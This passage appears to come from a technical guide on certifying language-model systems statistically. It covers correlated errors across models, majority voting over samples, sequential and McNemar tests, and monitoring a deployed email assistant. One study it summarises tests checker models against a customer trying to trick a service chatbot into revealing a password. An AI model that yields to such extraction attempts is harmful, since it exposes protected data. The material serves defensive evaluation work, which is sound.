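| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 0.843 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one model correct | 0.984 |

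On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Majority voting was much more accurate than the average model, but four models beat it. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for an operator who can use the best model. If the models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting achieved about two fifths of that possible gain over the average model, close to the share that Nogueira and colleagues found for programs.

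The last row of the table shows that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but an operator can't reach that accuracy without a way to tell which model is right.

### Measuring joint failure before claiming credit for it

The safest way to test a group of models is to treat it as one system. The tester runs every model on each input, applies the vote and has the grader judge only the result. The tester can then apply the zero-failure rule without assuming that the models fail independently. The test requires as many inputs as it would for a single model, although a group whose vote works well is more likely to pass.

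Multiplying two models' separate failure rates can give a lower joint failure rate than the data support. Suppose two models each fail on 30 of 3,000 inputs, but never on the same one. Multiplying their rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the test supports an upper bound of only 1 in 1,000. Even if the models failed together five times as often as independence predicts, the test would have a 22% chance of showing no joint failures. Butler and Finelli conclude that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments can refute independence but never establish it.

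Agreement between models can't replace the grader in such a test. Some early supporters of N-version programming proposed running two programs on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. This would miss every case in which both programs give the same wrong answer, which is the failure the tester most needs to find.

A system that uses two models and stops when they disagree can be tested with fewer model calls and less grading. The tester runs the first model on every input and the second only on inputs where the first failed. In the example above, the second model would run on 30 questions instead of 3,000. An undetected failure is any case in which both models give the same wrong answer. The test still needs as many inputs as the zero-failure rule requires. The tester also needs a separate estimate of how often the system stops, because a pair that disagrees on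 every tenth request may be safe but of little use.

An operator deciding whether to pay for several models should compare their combined vote with the best single model on the same inputs. The average model is too easy to beat, as the Colombian results show. If the operator uses test results to pick the best model or the best group of three, that choice has to pass another test on fresh inputs. Ron and colleagues' 48 programs can form 17,296 groups of three, and some would look perfect in a short test by luck.

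The test should also vary whatever the models share. In the coding-agent experiment, every agent received the same specification, and some programs failed because it was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Models that answer customers' questions may likewise share a system prompt, a search tool or a set of company documents, and a mistake in any of these can make them all vote for the same wrong answer.

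## Using a majority vote over samples from one model

An operator with only one model can still hold a vote by asking it the same question several times. *Self-consistency*, a method from 2022, samples several solutions to one problem and returns the most common final answer. Researchers usually call this a majority vote, even when no answer gets more than half of the samples. The votes are all draws from one output distribution, whereas the voters in Knight and Leveson's experiment were different programs. The answers have to be easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

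### A vote of three on Systems A and B

Suppose again that a vote of three fails whenever at least two of the samples fail. For an input x, the vote fails with probability 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³, as it would for three independent programs. On System A, p(x) is 0.01 for every input, so the vote fails 0.03% of the time, about 34 times less often than a single sample. On System B, a bad input fails on all three samples and the other inputs never fail, so the failure rate stays at 1%. System A needs an average of just over two samples per input, because the software draws a third only when the first two disagree.

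Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between repeated runs on one problem, but this does not imply the result for System A. All the samples for an input share the same p(x), so Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separate programs applies here too, with p(x) in place of the difficulty of an input. If the first sample fails, the input is probably one of the harder ones, so the second sample is more likely to fail too.

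The benefit for systems between A and B depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. The two middle columns below assume that p(x) follows a beta distribution. The last row assumes that all failures on an input give the same wrong answer, so with unlimited samples the vote fails on every input whose p(x) is above one half.

| | System A (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | System B (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
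| One sample | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vote of three | 0.03% | 0.29% | 0.84% | 1% |
| Unlimited samples | 0% | 0.005% | 0.70% | 1% |

Bay and Yearick measured correlations ρ of around 0.5 on mathematics problems. If a system with a 1% failure rate had the same correlation, a majority vote over three samples would remove only 16% of its failures, and no number of samples would remove more than about 30%.

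### Why more samples can make an answer worse

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. To prove this, fix an input and suppose that the model gives its most common answer with probability q₁ and the runner-up with probability q₂. Compare the most common answer with any one rival. Each sample adds one to its lead, subtracts one or leaves it unchanged, and on average the lead grows by at least d = q₁ − q₂. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the lead is zero or negative after n samples is at most exp(−nd²/2). If there are m possible answers, there are m − 1 rivals, so

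chance that the most common answer does not win ≤ (m − 1) × exp(−nd²/2)

This shrinks to zero as n grows, provided the top two answers are not exactly tied. Bay and Yearick prove the same result using the law of large numbers.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time:

| Samples | Chance that the vote is correct | Chance that at least one sample is correct |
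|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 78% |
| 15 | 21% | 99.95% |
| 101 | 2% | almost 100% |

The correct answer almost certainly appears among 101 samples, but the vote almost certainly rejects it.

A correct answer can also win with less than half of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote over many samples is nearly always right. Bay and Yearick found many such cases when they analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B to each of 500 competition problems. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. Voting therefore raised accuracy from about 27% for a single sample to 45%. Accuracy levelled off there after about 64 samples, although a correct answer appeared among the 256 on 88% of the problems.

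Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared majority voting with single samples on 198 graduate-level science questions. A majority vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger. Both models are small and got most of these questions wrong, so voting would reduce accuracy on fewer questions for a better model.

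Whether voting helps a system pass certification depends on the form of the claim. Voting pushes each input's failure probability towards 0 or 1, so it can help a system meet a limit on the average failure rate while increasing the share of bad inputs. It also makes retrying less useful, because an input that fails 60% of the time on single samples can fail 79% of the time after a vote of 15.

### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes

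Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but also makes their remaining wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3 models, whose users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The study used 1,171 questions from five benchmarks and drew eight samples per question from each of eight model configurations, for a total of 74,944 samples. Four of the configurations were a small and a large Qwen3 model, each with reasoning on and off.

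For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, would match:

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If five samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer, the chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two models on five benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the match rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the small model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the large one. Because models get fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, and those may be the harder ones, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. All nine comparisons with enough such questions gave the same result. Several of the individual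 differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that they all point the same way, and all of it comes from one family of models.

One might expect voting to be less useful with reasoning on. On MATH-500, however, it removed about the same share of failures either way:

| | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote of eight | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% |
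| Small model, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% |
| Large model, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% |
| Large model, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% |

Across all eight configurations, the average share was 25% for both groups. Althoubi attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning makes the errors more alike, but it also puts fewer questions at risk of a wrong vote. In the Qwen3 models, fewer than half of the samples were correct on 37% of questions without reasoning and on 14% with it, averaged over the five benchmarks.

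Either way, voting removed far fewer failures than it would on a system like System A. With reasoning on, a vote of eight from the small model failed 3.6% of the time. It would have failed less than 0.05% of the time if the model had the same 5.2% failure rate on every question.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found similar repetition on the test that American law schools use for admissions. Eight reasoning models answered each of 1,037 questions five times. The six larger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. When they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. Voting never raised a larger model's accuracy by two percentage points or more.

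But those models had few errors to remove. GPT-5's vote corrected 18 of about 28 errors in its first samples and introduced none, which raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. That gain may overstate the benefit, because GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate run with one answer per question. For QwQ-32B, the vote corrected 11 of about 57 errors and introduced seven.

### When the right answer is missing from the samples

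One way to correct a wrong majority vote is to choose a different answer from the samples that lost. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often those samples include the correct answer. They took votes over 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When they were wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing between the samples could have corrected the other 57%.

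They then drew eight more responses per problem and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and run them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct votes wrong. With a threshold of five, they corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 wrong. Responses from a more accurate model corrected up to nine votes per 100, but using that model alone would have worked at least as well.

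Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried this in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting comes from a task made of many small, easy steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and their system made every move correctly.

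Instead of taking a fixed number of samples, the system samples each step until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is

pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ

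Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a partner of this kind, and one answer eventually wins, so

chance that the wrong answer wins = (1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If single samples are right 99% of the time, the odds in favour of the correct answer are 99ᵏ to 1:

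| Lead required, k | Error rate per step | Chance of a million steps without an error | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

One extra sample per step raises the chance of a flawless run from one in three to near certainty. In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's error rate per step was nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, so a lead of three votes was enough. At an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

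Several features of the task made this possible:

- The prompt contained the whole strategy, so the model only had to apply a short rule.
- The steps were tiny and nearly uniform. Each call received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
- Each step had one correct answer in a fixed format, so software could count votes by exact matching.
- The correct answers were known in advance, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before the full run.
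- The system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

Errors also seldom fell on the same step. In two preliminary runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 steps would go wrong twice, which still allows up to about 300 in the full puzzle. In the full run, more steps had their first two votes wrong than independent errors would produce, and discarding suspect replies reduced their number. One step took 18 votes, and in examples of the wrong replies to it, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

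The method would fail if a wrong answer were more common than the right one on even one step. If p is 0.4 on a single step, the vote gets that step right 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4. The whole task almost certainly fails, even if the other million steps are reliable. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long process, and suggest varying the wording of the prompt between samples.

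The run is also weak evidence about future runs. One success in one trial of the whole task gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the chance that the next run fails. The reasons to expect another success are the measured error rates and the similarity of the steps, and an agent handling insurance claims or repairing software would rarely have such uniform steps.

### Letting checkers vote and regenerating the output

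Voting on answers doesn't suit letters or advice, because two good replies are rarely identical. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol instead have models vote on whether to accept an output. One model writes the output, and n checkers independently approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the first model writes a new output and the checkers vote again. This can work even if bad outputs are more common than good ones, as long as the checkers can tell them apart.

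Let b be the share of generated outputs that are bad, and let B and G be the chances that a bad and a good output get enough approvals. The failure rate among accepted outputs is

bB / (bB + (1 − b)G)

Watts and Sokol tried the method on two inputs, one in which a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and one in which a customer tried to trick a service chatbot into revealing a password. Each test ran until the six checkers had accepted 1,000 outputs. The simple formula assumes all bad outputs are equally likely to be approved, while the cautious estimate allows for some being more convincing than others.

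| | Failure rate without checkers | Simple formula | Cautious estimate | Measured with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 62% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 22% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the simple formula produces these predictions only with a threshold of three. With four, it would give 3.7% and 0.4%.

The password checkers also reduced the rate of bad outputs by less than the 22% figure suggests. That figure came from 50 earlier outputs. In the test itself, 168 of the 1,137 generated outputs were bad, so the checkers cut the rate from 14.8% to 3.2%. With the lower starting rate, the simple formula predicts 1.4%, less than half of what Watts and Sokol measured. Some bad outputs were evidently much more likely than others to get past the checkers.

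Watts and Sokol prove that, with suitable choices of n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checking. Extrapolating from their cautious estimates, they put the cost of reaching one failure in a trillion at 109 and 160 times that of an unchecked output. The proof assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. If that output is bad, adding checkers and raising the threshold makes the system select it more reliably, just as a larger majority vote more reliably selects a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can fully guarantee the assumption when there are so many possible outputs. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were bad but very convincing, a sample of 50 would contain none of them 95% of the time.

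### Testing the vote as one system

Watts and Sokol advise anyone with a high-stakes use to run their own experiments before deployment. As with a vote across models, the grader should judge only the final output, so each input counts as one trial however many samples it takes. Supporting a limit of 0.03% on the failure rate takes about 10,000 inputs without a failure. The tested version includes the number of samples, the temperature, the rule for ties and the method of matching answers.

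Testing single samples takes less work than testing the vote. Without assumptions about p(x), however, a bound on single-sample failures supports only a slightly looser bound for a vote of three. After 299 single-sample trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1%. The formula for System A would turn this into 0.03% for the vote, but the trials are equally consistent with a system like System B, for which voting has no effect. The ratio of the vote's failure probability to p(x) is 3p(x) − 2p(x)², which is never more than 1.125, so a bound of 1% on single samples gives 1.125% for the vote. For votes of any size, the failure rate can be at most double that of single samples.

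### What agreement between samples can signal

Disagreement among samples is a useful warning, but it can reveal only inputs on which the model's answers vary, not those on which the model is consistently wrong. An operator might take three samples per input, accept only unanimous answers, and refer the other inputs to a person. With System A, the operator would refer about 3% of inputs, and at most about one in a million accepted answers would be wrong. With System B, the operator would refer no inputs, and 1% of accepted answers would be wrong.

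Real systems again fall in between. In Althoubi's tests of the Qwen3 models, a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement among the samples than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% to 96% of the time. Agreement is therefore a good way to decide which answers a person should check first, but it is much less reliable as a guarantee that an answer is right. In Bahuguna's tests, when at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the vote was right on only 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

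Better models make fewer mistakes, but checking for agreement can still miss many of those that remain. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, using reworded versions of each question instead of repeated samples. It calls consistent but wrong answers "not detectable by agreement-based signals". Bahuguna cites results from Zhang and others for the same two models on financial questions. In those results, 60% of all errors came with high consistency, and in more than three quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

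An operator who wants to release unanimous answers without review can make a separate claim about their failure rate. The tester draws inputs from the operational profile, keeps those on which all the samples agree, and has an independent grader check the answers. If 2,995 unanimous answers contain no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.1%.

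## Accepting, retesting and monitoring a changing system

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer each customer email with one reply, and will accept at most one serious failure in 1,000 replies. This example shows how the parts of an acceptance test fit together and what happens when the system later changes.

### An acceptance test from start to finish

The company first writes down its claim that version 4.2 of the assistant, with a listed model, prompt, settings and serving software, fails on at most 0.1% of the emails it receives. A reply fails if it gives wrong advice that could cost the customer money or if it reveals somebody else's data. The tester draws emails at random from three months of logs that the developer has not seen, and samples one reply to each.

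A second model reads every reply and flags suspicious ones, and reviewers decide which of these are real failures. To measure how many failures this process misses, the tester slips in 100 known failures from complaints and incident reports. The process catches 90 of them, so at 97.5% confidence it catches at least 82% of such failures.

The developer expects a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a plan that allows no confirmed failures would take about 4,480 emails but reject the assistant a third of the time. With 8,800 emails and two failures allowed, the chance of rejection falls to 5%, so the company chooses that plan. Everyone can work out in advance what each result will mean:

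| Confirmed failures in 8,800 replies | 95% upper bound, allowing for missed failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051% | Accept |
| 1 | 0.077% | Accept |
| 2 | 0.0996% | Accept |
| 3 | 0.121% | Do not accept |

In the test, the second model flags 93 replies and the reviewers confirm one failure. The company issues this certificate:

> Version 4.2 of the assistant, as listed in Appendix A, answered 8,800 customer emails drawn at random from those received between August and October 2026. Reviewers confirmed one serious failure, as defined in Appendix B. Allowing for missed failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for such emails is 0.077%, below the 0.1% limit. This was the first attempt to certify the assistant. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks. It lapses on 31 May 2027, or earlier if any listed component changes.

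### Why a tester can't stop when the result looks good

A fixed-size test is valid only if the results don't influence when it ends. Suppose a tester with a perfect grader recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate after every trial and stops as soon as it drops to 0.1%. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% can then pass at 2,995 trials with no failures, at 4,742 with one, at 6,294 with two, and so on. Its chance of having passed is 5% at the first of these points, 9.4% by the third and 12.8% by the sixth, at about 10,500 trials. If testing continues indefinitely, the system will eventually pass.

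Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that a tester can stop early without this problem. The tester names a good failure rate p₀, here 1 in 10,000, and a bad rate p₁, here the limit of 1 in 1,000. After n trials with k failures, the *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the results are at the two rates:

ratio = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.9991. The tester accepts the system when the ratio falls to 1/20, rejects it when the ratio reaches 20, and otherwise runs another trial.

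| Failures so far | Accept at trial | Reject if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | never |
| 1 | 5,885 | never |
| 2 | 8,443 | 1,789 |
| 3 | 11,001 | 4,347 |

The consumer's risk is at most 5%, however long the test runs, because any sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at most a twentieth as probable at the bad rate as at the good one. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to no more than 1 at the good rate, and so to no more than 1/20 at the bad rate. The same argument limits the chance of rejecting a good system. RAC, a US defence centre for reliability analysis, instead uses Wald's approximate thresholds, which here would be 1/19 and 19 and would let the consumer's risk slightly exceed 5%.

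A system at the good rate passes 98% of the time and needs about 4,200 trials on average. The fixed plan that allows two failures has a similar pass rate but takes 6,294 trials, so the sequential test needs a third fewer on average. For a system exactly at the limit, the average is about 2,500. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error risks needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen rates. Between those rates, the average can exceed that of a fixed-size test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. In this example the average reaches about 5,500 at a failure rate of 4 in 10,000, and a single test can run much longer. A tester with a limited budget can set a maximum number of trials in advance and refuse acceptance if there is no decision by then, which does not increase the consumer's risk.

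Saving runs matters most when each run is expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that checking an agent on 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. Bhardwaj expected Wald's test to save about half of the runs, and in experiments it saved 78%. The framework reports "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to decide, so users don't have to count an undecided test as a pass.

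Wald's test gives a verdict on one limit. A *confidence sequence* gives a bound after every trial, and all the bounds hold together with the stated confidence. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the general method: for every possible failure rate, keep a running score of the evidence against it, and discard the rate once the score reaches 20. If the score is the likelihood ratio of p₀ to the candidate rate, the upper bound after n clean trials is about

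3/n + p₀

After 10,000 clean trials this gives 0.04%, compared with 0.03% from a fixed-size test. The figure is higher because this method lets testers stop at any time.

The choice of confidence sequence greatly affects how many trials are needed to show that failures are rare. The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality and would require about 3.4 million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1%.

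### Fixing failures and testing again

When a system fails its test, the developer usually repairs it and tries again. If the repairs leave the failure rate at the limit, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A buyer who sees only the successful test can't tell how many attempts failed before it.

Reusing the test inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose System B, which always fails on 1% of inputs, fails on 30 of 3,000 test emails. The developer adds a rule for each of the 30, and the system then passes the same test with no failures, but it still fails on almost 1% of other emails. It would have essentially no chance of passing a test with 3,000 new emails. The old failures can still be used to check that the repairs work, but each acceptance test needs new inputs.

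Even with fresh inputs, the 5% risks add up over repeated attempts. To limit the total, the buyer and developer can agree on an error budget for the whole series. For example, they can allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt and halve it each time, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 with no failures allowed, the first attempt takes 3,688 trials, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073. Each retry needs only about 690 more trials than the attempt before it.

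The budget works only if every attempt counts, including tests the developer abandoned halfway. The developer should register each attempt with the buyer before starting it, and the certificate should include the total number of attempts. The developer can still run any number of private tests during development, as long as they use other inputs and nobody offers them as evidence for acceptance.

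### What a change does to the certificate

A certificate covers only the version tested. Once the operator changes the model or prompt, the old result is no longer a valid bound, even if the change looks like an improvement. But if the change is small, the operator may be able to avoid a full retest.

To check an update to the serving software that should not change any replies, the operator runs both versions on the same emails, with the same seeds and bit-exact settings, and compares the replies by machine. If the replies differ on at most a share d of emails, the failure rate has risen by at most d. The assistant's certified bound was 0.077%, which leaves room for an increase of 0.023 percentage points. If about 13,000 pairs of replies are all identical, the operator can conclude that d is below 0.023% without grading any of them. Either result could be wrong, so the two together guarantee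 only 90% confidence.

Customers of a hosted model may not know that it has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from 31 commercial services running Llama models with replies from Meta's published weights. In summer 2024, 11 of the services had a different output distribution. The test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which repeatedly sends one short prompt and tracks the probabilities the service reports for a single output token. It relies on the fact that changes such as fine-tuning usually alter all of a model's weights. Detecting a change with either method gives the operator a reason to retest, but doesn't show whether the system got worse.

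### McNemar's test for degradation

To find out whether a new version is worse, the tester can run both versions on the same inputs and look only at those where one passed and the other failed. If neither version is better, each of these results is equally likely to have changed in either direction. For example, if 40 of 60 changed results got worse, the probability of seeing 40 or more by chance is 0.7%, which is strong evidence that the new version is worse. McNemar published the original test in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, ICLR 2026) adapts it into an exact one-sided test for language models.

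They applied it to compressed versions of several models on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. For each comparison, they calculated three p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had got worse). The first was based on all the questions pooled together, the second on the largest drop on a single benchmark, and the third on the combined evidence from all six. They flagged a model if any of the three was below 5%.

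| Change | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Results that changed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | No |
| Llama 8B, different GPU type | −0.14 | 2.7% | No |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | No |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and stored context | 0.79 | 9.0% | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and stored context | 0.29 | 4.2% | Yes |

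The direction of the changes matters more than their number. In the two middle rows, nearly the same share of results changed, but only one version got worse.

The evidence that the 70B model degraded is weaker than Kübler and colleagues suggest when they say their tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation. The model's smallest p-value was 2.5%, and flagging a model when any of three tests falls below 5% can give false alarms up to 15% of the time. A threshold of 1.7% for each test would keep the overall false alarm rate to 5%, and would not have flagged this model.

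They also suggest dropping questions whose results rarely change. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions had the same result in all ten trial runs, and a shorter test without such questions kept 86% to 89% of the changes. This would be risky for the email assistant because it passes on nearly every input, so the shorter test would leave out most of the emails on which a new version might start to fail. When failures are rare, few results may change between versions, and with fewer than five changes the statistical test can't reach the 5% threshold even if every change is for the worse.

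### Testing whether the output distribution has changed

McNemar's test needs a grader. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, instead test whether the meaning of the outputs has shifted after a change of prompt or model:

1. Sample k replies before the change and k after it.
2. Convert each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar each pair of replies is.
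3. Compare the similarities among the old replies with the similarities between old and new ones, and summarize the difference in one number.
4. Shuffle the 2k replies into two random groups many times and recalculate the number each time. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the change probably had an effect.

In one experiment, a medical question was preceded by an instruction to play a role, such as "Act as a doctor". For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the replies significantly, but two of the four unrelated roles, comedian and conference reviewer, did. Another experiment replaced GPT-4 with each of eight other models, and the test found a significant difference for only two, Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, was not significant (p = 0.10).

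In a poster by Rauba and colleagues, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected between 2% and 23% of the changes to a patient's details that should have altered the medical advice, depending on the model. Some changes may have been missed because they didn't affect the model's output. For example, if a model's advice doesn't depend on a patient's cholesterol level, the test can't detect a change in that level. Rauba and colleagues state that the lack of a significant difference does not imply identical distributions. A significant difference may also be harmless, for example when a new version is only more polite.

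### Failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence

A test can miss a difference because the difference is small or because there is too little data. Kübler and colleagues did not flag an 8-bit version of Mistral Small, whose accuracy fell by 0.09 points with a standard error of 0.16. That result is consistent with a true drop of up to about 0.35 points. If the email assistant's failure rate rose by 0.35 points, the increase alone would be three and a half times its limit on failures.

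Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that a claim of equivalence needs a margin declared in advance and enough data to show that the difference is smaller than that margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin. Equal scores are not enough to show equivalence. Among 1,707 comparisons, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

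If the two versions disagree on a share c of inputs and the margin is m, Singh calculates the number of inputs as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × c / m²

With 12% disagreement and a margin m of two percentage points, the formula gives 1,855. Singh describes this as giving two equally good versions an 80% chance of passing. But a test of equivalence has to rule out both a drop and a rise of more than m, and the chance of doing both is only 60%. An operator only needs to show that the new version is not worse by more than m, and the formula is right for that one-sided test.

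For the email assistant, even the one-sided test is impractical. Suppose each version fails on a different 0.1% of emails, so that c is 0.2%, and the operator wants to rule out an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the failure rate. The formula gives about 49,000 emails, each answered by both versions. The original acceptance test took 8,800, so certifying the new version from scratch needs fewer emails.

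### Monitoring in service

If the assistant answers 130,000 emails a month, a failure rate at the limit means 130 serious failures a month. The company will not see most of them, because customers complain when they lose money but seldom when a wrong answer favours them or sounds plausible. If customers report one failure in ten, the company hears about 13. It can therefore use complaints to show that the failure rate is too high, but not that it is low enough.

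To estimate the rate, the company has to audit a random sample of replies, using the same grader and reviewers as in the acceptance test. With 1,000 replies a month, it has 6,000 after half a year. The company will check the result every month, so it needs a confidence sequence. Ignoring missed failures, the sequence described earlier gives these bounds:

| Confirmed failures in 6,000 audited replies | 95% upper bound |
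|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.15% |

With two failures, the company would have to audit another 2,443 replies without a failure to get back to 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds the same sensitivity in Bayesian assessments, where each additional failure requires significantly more operational testing. It also warns that unless an assessor has a certain level of confidence before operational testing begins, even favourable results can eventually reduce that confidence.

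Audit results can be pooled only while the system and its inputs stay the same. A long clean record can hide a recent problem. If the failure rate rises to 0.3% after 6,000 audits without a failure, the next month's 1,000 audits will contain about three failures. The rate over all 7,000 audits will be only about 0.04%, although the current rate is three times the 0.1% limit.

The company can catch this by running a separate test that starts afresh each month. The test again uses Wald's ratio, comparing a failure rate of 5 in 1,000 with the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, each pass multiplies it by 0.996, and the alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 20. This happens if the second failure of the month comes within the first 57 replies, the third within 459 or the fourth within 861, or if there is a fifth at any point. If the rate jumps to 5 in 1,000, the company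 will find out within a month 68% of the time and within two months 90% of the time. A system exactly at the limit would set off the alarm in about 2% of months.

### When to withdraw acceptance

The company should withdraw the certificate when the monthly alarm goes off or when complaints alone reveal more failures than the limit allows. A single failure is not a reason to withdraw it, because the limit allows for some. The company should also withdraw the certificate if the evidence behind it turns out to be wrong, for instance because the developer had seen the test emails or the reviewers catch fewer failures than the test assumed. An unannounced change by the model's provider has the same effect as a change by the company itself.

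The company should decide before launch what happens next, since it can't leave customers without replies while it runs another test. It could return to an earlier certified version if the fault came with an update, or have staff approve each reply before it goes out. If only one kind of email causes the failures, the company can send those to staff and keep the assistant for the rest. It then needs a separate bound on the failure rate for the remaining emails, which it can calculate from the original test results if it defined that category in advance.
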